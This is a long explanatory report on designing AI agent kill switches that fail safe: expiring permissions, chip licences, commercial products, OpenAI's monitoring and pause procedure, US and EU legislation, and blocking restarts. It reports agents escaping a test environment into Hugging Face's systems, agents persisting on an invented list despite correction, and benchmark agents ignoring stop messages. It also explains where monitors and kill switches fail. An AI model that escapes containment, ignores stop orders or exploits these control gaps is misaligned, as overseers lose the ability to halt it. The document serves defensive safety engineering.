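Halving both the length of the permission and the interval between renewal attempts only doubles the number of spurious trips. If only the permission is shortened, there is time for just two attempts, and spurious trips become 10,000 times as common. Making the permission very short brings little more benefit, because the clock error and the unfinished action always add 6 seconds to the delay before the agent stops.

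The figures for spurious trips assume that renewal attempts fail independently, but a controller outage is a common-cause failure that makes every attempt fail while it lasts. With 60-second permissions, a 48-second outage is enough to stop every agent, because it covers all four attempts even for an agent that renewed just before the outage began.

Outages are likely to cause far more trips than independent losses. A controller that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that downtime were split into 105 outages of five minutes each, every agent with a 60-second permission would trip 105 times a year, about 4,000 times as often as from independent losses. Ten-minute permissions would outlast these outages, but an agent that someone wanted to stop could then run for ten minutes. A backup controller would let the company keep the short permission, but it would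 also give an intruder a second place to issue false permissions.

### Chips that need a licence

The most ambitious version puts the cut-off inside the chips that run AI models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this for the specialised chips in data centres. Each chip would contain a security module that checks for up-to-date firmware (the chip's built-in software) and, where the rules require one, an up-to-date operating licence. The licence is a key that works for only one chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically. If a required licence was missing or out of date, the module would block the chip from operating.

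CNAS's report was mainly about smuggling, not runaway agents. The regulator would refuse to renew the licence of any chip bought in breach of export controls. Renewal could also depend on other conditions. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) includes a suggestion from Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, that a company be allowed to deploy a model only if the model scores above a threshold on a safety evaluation.

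According to CNAS, many chips already have much of the necessary hardware, such as the mechanism that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorised apps. These features are not designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS therefore proposed starting with firmware updates, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally making chips that resist it. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

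The case for an expiring licence over a stop command is especially strong for chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a licence as the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. If the owner blocks a renewal, the licence expires and the chip turns off.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Instead of one security module, each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some simple but essential operation such as addition or the routing of data. Every block holds a usage allowance:

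1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. An old licence won't work again, because the next request uses a different number.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
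5. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls, which makes the chip's calculations come out wrong.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

This is a one-out-of-10,000 arrangement, since any single block can disrupt the chip's work, and like other such arrangements it is prone to spurious trips. If each block failed in the off state once in a million years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would fail about once a century. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would lose about 100 of them a year.

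Petrie's allowance counts operations instead of seconds, so a slow or frozen clock can't extend it. But an idle chip uses none of its allowance, so an owner could obtain a licence, leave the chip switched on and use the allowance months later, after the authority had decided to stop renewing the licence. To stop an agent promptly, the chip would also need a time limit.

Some proposals slow the chip down when the licence expires instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says a chip with an expired licence may shut down or run at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme that cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would make training a large model impractical, but it might not stop an agent, because running a model takes far less computing power than training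 one, and 1,000 chips at 1 per cent still do the work of ten.

### What engineers have built since 2024

Hardware developers have made some progress since the CNAS report. In November 2024, projects to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype, according to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* But in April 2026 Ansari still rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari chose the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed. The nearest commercial product in Ansari's survey is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

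*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., November 2026) proposes a lease-based design that puts a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. A regulator's computer sends the radio challenges at random times, and the delay before each reply indicates whether the chip is near an approved site. After each successful check, the chip receives a signed lease. When the lease expires, the chip stops computing until it passes another check. A watchdog in the package lets the lease expire if the challenges stop arriving, so cutting the radio link also stops the chip.

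Rajaraman and colleagues' results show why a missed renewal should not disable a chip permanently. The timing test rejects about one honest reply in 1,000, so an honest chip has a 63 per cent chance of at least one rejection in 1,000 checks. An earlier design, PowerCATS, permanently disabled a chip by erasing its key after a failed check. When the researchers applied that rule to simulated replies from 20 honest chips, it disabled 11 of them. With leases, no chip stopped for more than one check. The researchers simulated one chip at a time on an otherwise idle radio cell. They left the length of the lease for regulators to decide.

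The systems now in use track chips without stopping them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software. Nvidia's system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that such software only reports where a chip is, so someone else has to act.

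Proposed US chip legislation has the same limit. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act would verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the bill would not mandate kill switches. A location signal would become a holding signal only if the chip stopped working when it could not confirm its location.

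NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Security updates and layers of protection can make an intrusion less likely, but a licence system still gives one authority the power to stop every chip it covers. Ansari considers the political obstacles greater than the technical ones because many governments would refuse to depend on a licence that another country could withhold. Petrie suggests sharing the signing key among several parties who would have to cooperate to use it. This would make it harder for one party to issue a licence alone, but if all of them had to agree, any one could block it.

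### A message to every chip, every minute

In September 2026, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct proposal for a holding signal. He told Hall that each data-centre chip could depend on a keep-alive signal from the authorities: "Every minute, some message must come in." If the message did not arrive, the system would not operate.

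Sending the messages would be manageable. If each of a million chips needed one message a minute, the authority would have to send about 17,000 a second. Making sure they arrive is harder. If a chip stopped whenever one message failed to arrive, a 1 per cent loss rate would stop it about 5,300 times a year. If each permission lasted 60 seconds, with renewal attempts every 12 seconds, the same loss rate would stop a chip only about once every 38 years. But large training runs use thousands of chips that wait for one another's results, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. A run on 10,000 chips would still be interrupted about five times a week, even if the controller never had an outage.

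Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or even use storage devices to carry the licences to the chips. This is much longer than Nitzberg's minute because the two designs address different dangers. A few extra days hardly matter when someone has smuggled a chip abroad and plans to use it for years, but an agent copying files or attacking a network could finish long before a licence lasting days expired.

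Chip licences also can't be used to stop only one agent, because a data-centre chip may process requests from hundreds of agents, and one agent's requests may go to many chips. Refusing to renew the licences would stop every agent that depends on those chips, including harmless ones. Expiring credentials suit the ordinary case of one misbehaving agent. Chip licences would suit an emergency in which nobody knew which agents to stop, or in which an agent had obtained credentials that the controller didn't issue.

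Even a worldwide licence system would leave older chips uncovered for years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. During those five and a half to eight years, an agent with access to older chips would need no licence to run on them.

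## Do today's AI kill switches and bills make off the default?

Chip licences are still years away, so anyone who has to stop an AI agent in December 2026 depends on the products, company procedures and laws that exist now. With several commercial kill switches, the agent keeps running if nobody can send the stop command or the command never arrives. The same is true under the emergency procedure that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described in August 2026, and the main kill switch bill in the US Congress would allow agents to keep running in that situation. Some companies sell controls that hold an agent back until an approval arrives, but they don't call them kill switches.

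### Where a kill switch can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the AI's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them.

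Before anyone can give a useful shutdown order, according to Feldgoise and colleagues, they may need to know:

- where the incident is coming from
- which intervention would stop it with the least disruption
- who controls that intervention and how to reach them
- how to check that it worked.

With a stop command, the agent keeps running while people look for the answers. Feldgoise and colleagues mention an agent that escapes from a contained environment without its developer noticing, in which case nobody would start looking. A controller that issues run permissions can withhold the next renewal as soon as control is in doubt, without first locating the agent. This only helps if the computers and accounts the agent has reached also require a permission.

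### Switches that companies can buy

Most of the commercial products control an agent's access to its model or accounts. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that works at a gateway, a program through which customers route their agents' requests. The setup guide, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes two policies that customers apply together. The first monitors traffic and flags risky behaviour for a person to review, and the second blocks a flagged agent's access.

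An operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says that on most other platforms, an operator can only shut down the software environment that the agents share, which also stops the healthy agents and takes several minutes.

If the operator's order to block the agent doesn't reach MuleSoft's gateway, the agent's requests keep going through. Axios quotes the company as promising, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." That promise covers an order the gateway has received, but it doesn't help when the operator is asleep, hasn't noticed the problem or can't connect.

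The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an AI Kill Switch that terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again anywhere in the customer's organisation. The version launched on 3 November does less, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). It can block an agent's access to its model through a gateway, but the controls for computers, cloud systems, logins, apps and browsers are unfinished. Scripts the agent has already started may therefore keep running.

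CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, compares the company's AI kill switch to a circuit breaker (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). The comparison is inexact because a circuit breaker trips by itself, while CrowdStrike's software detects what an agent is doing but leaves a person to decide whether to cut it off. A person also has to reinstate the agent, much like pressing the reset button on an active RCD. The switch has no holding signal, so a customer's agent can run indefinitely if nobody does anything. CrowdStrike's product page doesn't mention what happens if the command to stop an agent is lost.

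Okta, which manages logins for other companies, has a kill switch that acts on credentials. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises the agent, after which the agent cannot obtain new access tokens. If its tokens last an hour, an agent that renewed one just before the administrator acted could use it for almost another hour, unless something else revoked it.

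Okta's tokens already provide the holding signal that an expiring permission needs, but the agent can get its next token without anyone deciding that it should continue. Okta states that policy violations, unusual behaviour and other warning signs do not trigger the switch. If each renewal required a person's recent approval, an administrator's absence would stop the agent instead of leaving it on.

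ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one product that acts without a person. It monitors triggers, the events that set an agent to work. If a trigger keeps firing on the same records, the product sends an alert and can disable the trigger once the number of repeats passes a threshold. It is meant to keep customers from paying for useless repetition. A single harmful action by an agent would not reach the threshold.

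Losing the stop command is only one way for a kill switch to fail. The part that carries out the command can also break:

| Product | What it cuts | If the stop command never arrives | If the gateway, server or monitor breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft | Access through the gateway | Agent keeps running | Agent loses its model, unless it has another route to one |
| CrowdStrike | Access to the model | Agent keeps running | Agent loses its model, unless it has another route to one |
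| Okta | New access tokens | Agent keeps running | Agent loses access as its tokens expire |
| ServiceNow | Triggers that start agents | No command needed | Agent keeps running |

The last column follows from where each product sits, and a customer's settings could change it. For example, a company worried about losing business might let traffic bypass a crashed gateway, and its agents would then run with no kill switch. Still, some of these products are already de-energise-to-trip in one respect, because agents that can only reach a model through a gateway need that gateway to be working, although they don't need anyone to be watching it.

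Two other CrowdStrike features come closer to an active RCD than its kill switch does. An identity service gives agents short-lived credentials and adjusts their access as the estimated risk changes. The company's security-operations software also has an approval step, which pauses an agent when it tries to use a sensitive tool and resumes it only after an analyst approves. If no analyst responds, the agent should stay paused.

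### A pause within 30 minutes

AI developers also need to stop their own agents, including models that they haven't released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a stricter procedure:

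1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to slower and more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.
2. If the investigators find something concerning, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night.
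4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the fourth step, a team that has looked at the evidence and still isn't sure must pause the agent. This puts the burden of proof on keeping the agent running instead of on stopping it, and is the nearest thing in OpenAI's procedure to a default of off.

But someone has to carry out the pause. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company was still building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. On the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal". So in late August, the agent kept running if nobody responded to the page.

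Even if everyone meets their deadlines, an agent could run for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, because the two half-hours add up. The longest run with the 60-second permission in the earlier example was 66 seconds, but that count starts once people have decided to stop the agent, while the hour includes the time they take to decide. A controller could remove most of the difference by suspending renewals as soon as an alert arrived and letting people investigate while the agent was off, although every false alarm would then cause a spurious trip.

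The automatic termination that OpenAI is building would work like a dead man's switch for the responders, since their silence would stop the agent. But the countdown would start only after an alert, so it wouldn't begin if the detectors crashed or missed the problem. OpenAI could close part of this gap by using the monitor's regular "all clear" as a holding signal, so that a test ran only while the monitor kept reporting that it had checked the latest activity. OpenAI already requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations, but its August posts don't specify whether such a run stops when its monitor fails. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, so it already does most of the computing that such a signal would need.

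OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a faster way to stop customers' agents. Astra is the first model that the company rated as having a critical level of cybersecurity capability. In ordinary use, automated classifiers check its reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised, without waiting for staff. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while an agent that a customer runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops.

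OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes these checks as asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads what it has done. To stop the agent, the monitor therefore has to be working, detect the problem and get its stop command through. The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and also flag legitimate work. For some types of request, the monitor can also recognise and block later steps in the same conversation.

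Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions before the agent takes it. The reviewer then either blocks the action or prompts the user. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July incident. Because the action has to wait for the review, a designer can have the system block it if no answer arrives.

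### A stop message that the agent has to follow

MuleSoft's gateway can block an agent whatever its model outputs. The owner of a website that a malicious agent is attacking usually can't control the agent, its model or its credentials. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether the owner could stop the agent by putting a message on the page.

Their benchmark, KillBench, sends agents to seven test websites with 550 harmful instructions, such as to collect people's personal details or scan a shop's site for weaknesses. The instructions use ten known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The agents run on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen without its safety training. Some are also told to ignore any stop message they find.

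The researchers put the message on the second page that each agent visits. They count a success only if the agent stops as soon as it meets the message, before it has done anything harmful. Because some agents refuse the task before they get that far, the main score leaves those out:

**halt rate = agents that stop at the message / agents that had not already refused**

If 20 of 100 agents refuse on their own and 40 stop at the message, the halt rate is 40/80, or 50 per cent.

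Lee and colleagues compared four messages. They also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same messages, to see whether legitimate work would survive:

| Message on the page | Average halt rate, harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a text that an automated search chose because it led models to judge their task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
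| A direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning that cites computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters tuned on another model to cause refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest stop rate was 98.1 per cent, for AutoGuard against Grok-4.3 agents that could see images of the page. The averages are much lower because the outcome depends heavily on the model. Across all four messages, GPT-5.2 agents stopped 46.2 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 agents 8.9 per cent. When the agents had orders to ignore stop messages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4 per cent and the direct order's to 7.7 per cent. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the small gap between AutoGuard and the direct order may be due to chance. The models tested are also older than Astra.

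A message like this is energise-to-trip in an unusually demanding form. It has to reach the agent, and the agent then has to act on it:

**chance of stopping = chance that the message arrives × chance that the agent heeds it**

KillBench measures only the second factor, because the researchers ensured that every agent that reached the second page received the message. Their figures are therefore upper limits. In practice, an agent might skip the page, or its software might remove the message. If the message reached 90 per cent of agents, the best result would drop from 98.1 to 88.3 per cent, so the stop would fail about 12 times in 100. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10 failures in 100. At AutoGuard's average halt rate, the stop would fail 58 times in 100.

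An expired run permission removes the second factor, because the cut-off doesn't need the model's cooperation.

AutoGuard also stops agents from doing harmless tasks. With it on the page, they completed 22 per cent of these tasks instead of 79 per cent, and with the direct order they completed almost none. These failures are spurious trips, which occur because the message doesn't distinguish malicious use from legitimate use. Lee and colleagues suggest placing it only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments, which would at least leave the rest of the site usable.

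### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawmakers have started to require kill switches as well. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident two days earlier, but the draft Lieu published dates from 13 July, before either company had made the incident public. The bill is pending in the House and will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

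The draft covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to write rules that require these companies to maintain the technical capability to:

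- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider graduated responses to evidence of a credible risk. These could include slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

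Emergency orders come later in the sequence. The Secretary could issue one only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
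- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would then have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as possible and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would verify this with an audit or inspection.

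A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that full amount in 25 days.

The draft doesn't require a system to stop if the company loses the ability to stop it. A person or program has to activate each of the four capabilities, so a company could comply with an ordinary stop button. An emergency order adds more steps. Officials have to learn of the incident, agree that it qualifies and reach the company, and the company's switch then has to work. If any of these steps fails, the system stays on.

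Two of the four kinds of incident involve attacking the switch or trying to hide from it. In those cases, the government would be ordering the company to use a switch that the AI system might already have defeated.

The draft also doesn't require anyone to test the switch. If a technical defect puts a company in violation, the company has 30 days after the defect is discovered to fix it without penalty, but the defect may go unnoticed until an emergency. Process engineers use regular tests to try to limit dangerous undetected failures like this. An expiring permission would expose many such faults promptly by stopping the agent.

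Under the draft, an AI system that the government has ordered switched off stays off unless somebody decides otherwise. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request counts as denied if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days. Until there is an order, though, the system can keep running if nobody acts.

Lieu and Moran could make off the default with small changes to their bill. It could require a covered system to stop within a set time after the company loses contact with it or after the shutdown mechanism fails a check. The current wording doesn't rule out this design, because a company that stops its model by withholding a renewal has a technical capability to stop inference. CISA could also recommend the design in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

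The draft's exemption for testing may matter more than the missing default. The draft's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were taking a structured cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face. A company could argue that the exemption covers such an event, and the government could reply that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which supports the government's argument, but it doesn't define other structured testing.

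### Other proposals and the EU's stop button

Feldgoise and colleagues group H.R. 9917 with three other US measures: the Senate bill S. 5417, a House bill from Representative Kean, and executive order N-9-26, which California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They describe the proposed switches as ways to quickly interrupt an AI system, or restrict what it does, during a harmful incident. Some of the proposals would let officials order the use of a switch. Somebody must recognise the incident before such a switch can be used.

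Older commitments rely on the same idea. Lee and colleagues cite a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a summit in Seoul that year, where AI companies promised to activate a kill switch if they could not reduce intolerable risks. Lee and colleagues object that policymakers assumed such switches would work before anyone had tested them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article leaves the designer to work out what the safe state is. It may be off for a system that screens job applications, but a system that controls part of an electricity grid may need to hand control to a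 simpler program, which has to be running already when someone presses the button.

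## What stops an agent from starting again after it has been shut down?

After someone stops an agent, it can start again without anyone deciding that it should, because many computer systems treat a stopped program as a fault and restart it. Under industrial safety rules, a restart is a danger because machines have come back on while people were cleaning or repairing them.

### The worker keeps the key

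ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the international standard ISO 14118, defines an unexpected start-up as one that puts people at risk because they don't expect it. The cause may be a fault in the controls, someone touching a switch at the wrong moment, or power returning after an interruption. The standard describes four steps for making a machine safe to work on:

1. Disconnect it from every power supply.
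2. Lock the disconnecting switches if necessary, for instance when the worker can't keep them in sight.
3. Release or restrain any stored energy, such as a compressed spring or a raised part.
4. Check that the first three steps worked.

ISO 14118 requires measures against automatic restarts only "where necessary". Some US rules are stricter. The rule for mechanical power presses, quoted in Safety+Health's *Do your machines have anti-restart protection?*, requires someone to press the start button after the voltage returns. OSHA has no equally explicit rule for most other metalworking tools.

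A press that stays off until someone pushes its start button works like an active RCD. In both cases, the person who turns the power back on may not know that someone is inside the machine. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule for maintenance work, prevents this with a personal lock. The worker locks the main switch off with a lock that identifies its owner, and normally only that worker may remove it. Locking a push button isn't enough, because the button doesn't disconnect the machine's power. A worker who unplugs a tool and keeps sole control of the plug needs no lock.

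OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which introduced the lockout/tagout rule, forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths a year. It describes a worker who was changing the paddles inside an asphalt mixer when a colleague dusting the control room knocked a switch. The mixer's door closed on the worker's head and killed him. OSHA investigated 125 deaths on fixed machinery between 1974 and 1976 and attributed 31 of them to accidental activation.

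Incomplete shutdowns appear to kill more workers than restarts do. *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death*, a guide from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, reports that investigators examined 185 deaths during machine maintenance and similar work between 1982 and 2006. In 142 of them, failure to cut off or release all the energy contributed to the death. In 31, workers had cut the power but not locked it off.

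One victim was repairing a debarker, a machine that strips bark from logs. It had six electrical supplies and one compressed air supply. He locked off two of the electrical supplies, which left the automatic controls live, and the rollers closed on his head.

A lock also protects workers only if someone applies it. In *Circumstances of fatal lockout/tagout-related injuries in manufacturing*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008) found that nobody had attempted a lockout in at least 58.8 per cent of the deaths they reviewed. Such figures do not measure how well lockout works when workers follow the procedure.

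### Why computers restart what stops

A server may run unattended for years. If a program on it crashes overnight, restarting the program usually fixes the problem before customers complain. Freezer owners choose passive RCDs for much the same reason.

Several kinds of software can restart a program that has stopped. A process supervisor does this for programs on one computer, and a container orchestrator does it across many computers (a container is a program packaged with the files it needs). In Kubernetes, the best-known orchestrator, the operator typically sets how many copies of a program to keep running. If someone kills one copy without changing that number, Kubernetes starts another.

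A queue restarts unfinished jobs rather than the programs that were running them. It gives each job to one program and hides it from the others. If the program doesn't confirm within a set time that it has finished, the queue offers the job again.

Docker, a common tool for running containers, lets users choose whether a container that someone stopped by hand starts again when Docker itself restarts, for example after a reboot. The container starts again under the setting "always" and stays off under "unless-stopped". The second setting is a simple latch, but Docker keeps its record of the stop on the same computer, where an agent with administrator rights could change it.

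### An expired lease that starts another agent

Some agent systems go further and use an expired lease as the cue to continue the work. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* documents one of them. Marcus runs many agents in parallel, each on its own branch of a shared software project, and gives an agent a lease on each task it takes. The documentation includes this timed example:

- At 0 seconds, Agent-A takes a task.
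- At 40 seconds, it reports that the task is 15 per cent complete, which renews the lease.
- At 55 seconds, Agent-A dies because its terminal window has closed.
- At 175 seconds, Marcus finds that the lease has expired. It checks that the silence is unusually long for this agent, then returns the task to the list of available work with a note on how to pick up Agent-A's progress.
- At 180 seconds, Agent-B asks for work and gets the task.
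- At 181 seconds, Agent-B merges Agent-A's code into its own and continues from 15 per cent.

This is good engineering for a crash, but Marcus handles a killed terminal window the same way as a lost connection or a reboot. If an operator had closed the window because Agent-A was writing harmful code, another agent would have resumed the task 126 seconds later, with instructions to start by merging that code.

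Marcus' lease is also not a run permission. An agent extends its own lease whenever it calls one of Marcus' tools, even if its work is harmful. And an expired lease doesn't stop the agent that held it. If Marcus wrongly treats a slow agent as dead, the agent keeps working, and its next progress report creates a new lease. If a second agent has taken the task by then, both may be working on it.

Marcus already contains part of a remedy. It offers agents only tasks that have no owner, and it reserves some design work by entering "Marcus" as the owner. An operator could block a stopped task in the same way, by entering an owner that isn't an agent and removing the old lease so that its expiry couldn't clear the entry. But Marcus treats a task with an empty owner field as available, so a fault that erased the entry would make the task available again.

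### Seven ways back for one agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 14:00 on Monday, someone sees that the agent is paying some invoices twice, and an engineer kills its process. Unless the company has prepared for this, the agent or its work can come back in at least seven ways:

| Time | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00, Monday | Two sub-agents keep paying invoices, because the engineer killed only their parent | Make their permissions depend on the parent's |
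| 14:00 | The orchestrator starts a replacement | Set the number of copies to zero, and refuse new copies a run permission |
| 14:01 | The queue offers the unfinished invoices to another agent | Move them to a holding queue for a person to review |
| 14:02 | A standby system in another region detects that the first agent is silent and starts its own copy | Use the same off record in every region |
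| Until 14:50 | An access token issued at 13:50 still opens the bank account | Revoke it, and have the bank connection check whether it is out of date |
| 02:00, Tuesday | A scheduled job starts a new agent for the overnight invoices | Have the job check the off record first |
| Wednesday, after the repair | The new agent loads the old one's saved notes and repeats the mistake | Set the notes aside and start from a copy that someone has checked |

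An engineer who closes only two of these routes may believe that the agent is off, as the worker at the debarker believed of the machine. The company therefore needs to list the routes for each agent before anything goes wrong. Like the stored energy in the industrial rules, queued jobs, saved notes and valid tokens can set things moving after the main supply is off. OSHA requires workers to keep checking when stored energy could build up again, and a queue can also refill while the agent is off.

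Saved memory is the easiest route to overlook, because people expect a restart to clear a fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a chat and a file system. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues attribute this persistence to the agents' memory and stored files, both of which would survive a restart.

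After closing the routes, the engineer should test them. OSHA requires workers to verify that a machine has no power before they start work on it. For the payment agent, the engineer could put a test invoice in the queue, try the old token and ask the orchestrator to start a copy. Each attempt should fail. Companies could also adopt OSHA's yearly inspection, in which someone other than the people using a lockout procedure checks that it works.

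### Stopping the sub-agents

Reid and colleagues treat sub-agents that outlive their supervisor as a separate kind of failure, which they trace to poor management of agents' identities and life cycles. They recommend three controls:

- **Recursive shutdown:** when a supervising agent shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- **Limited lifespans:** each agent shuts down automatically after a set time.
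- **Caps:** the platform limits the number of sub-agents, how often they can call other services and how much computing power they use.

Recursive shutdown is energise-to-trip, because it works only if the parent agent is running to send the signal and every sub-agent receives it. In the payment example, the engineer killed the parent's process, so the parent could not send the signal. A misbehaving parent might also signal only some of its sub-agents. It is safer for the controller itself to keep the list of sub-agents and stop renewing their permissions.

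A limited lifespan needs no signal, so it still works when the parent has crashed. But the limit has to be long enough for the longest legitimate task. Suppose a parent starts 20 sub-agents with eight-hour lifespans, each capped at 10 calls a minute, and then crashes. The sub-agents could make up to 20 × 10 × 480 = 96,000 calls. The renewable 60-second permission described earlier would stop each agent within 66 seconds, limiting them to about 220 calls in total. A renewable permission can be short even when the task is long, because the controller can keep extending it.

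Reid and colleagues add that withdrawing permission mid-task must interrupt the agents. If a system checked permission only at the start of a task, the sub-agents could finish all the payments in their current batch.

### A latch made of software

An active RCD stays off because a spring holds its contacts apart. An agent's equivalent is a record that every route back has to consult. It needs four properties:

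1. **The agent and the orchestrator can't write to it.** They may read the record, but only the controller and a few named people can change it. The controller reads it before issuing or renewing any permission.
2. **A missing record means off.** The same applies if the record is unreadable or the system that stores it doesn't respond.
3. **It contains a generation number,** which goes up by one each time someone stops the agent. Permissions, tokens and queued jobs carry the number that was current when they were issued, and the system refuses any with an older number.
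4. **Only a named person can change it back to on,** after finding out why the agent was stopped.

With this latch, the orchestrator can restart the process repeatedly, but the new copy gets no run permission, just as a hedge trimmer plugged into a tripped RCD gets no power. Setting the number of copies to zero is still worthwhile because it saves computing power and stops anything the agent could do without passing through the cut-off.

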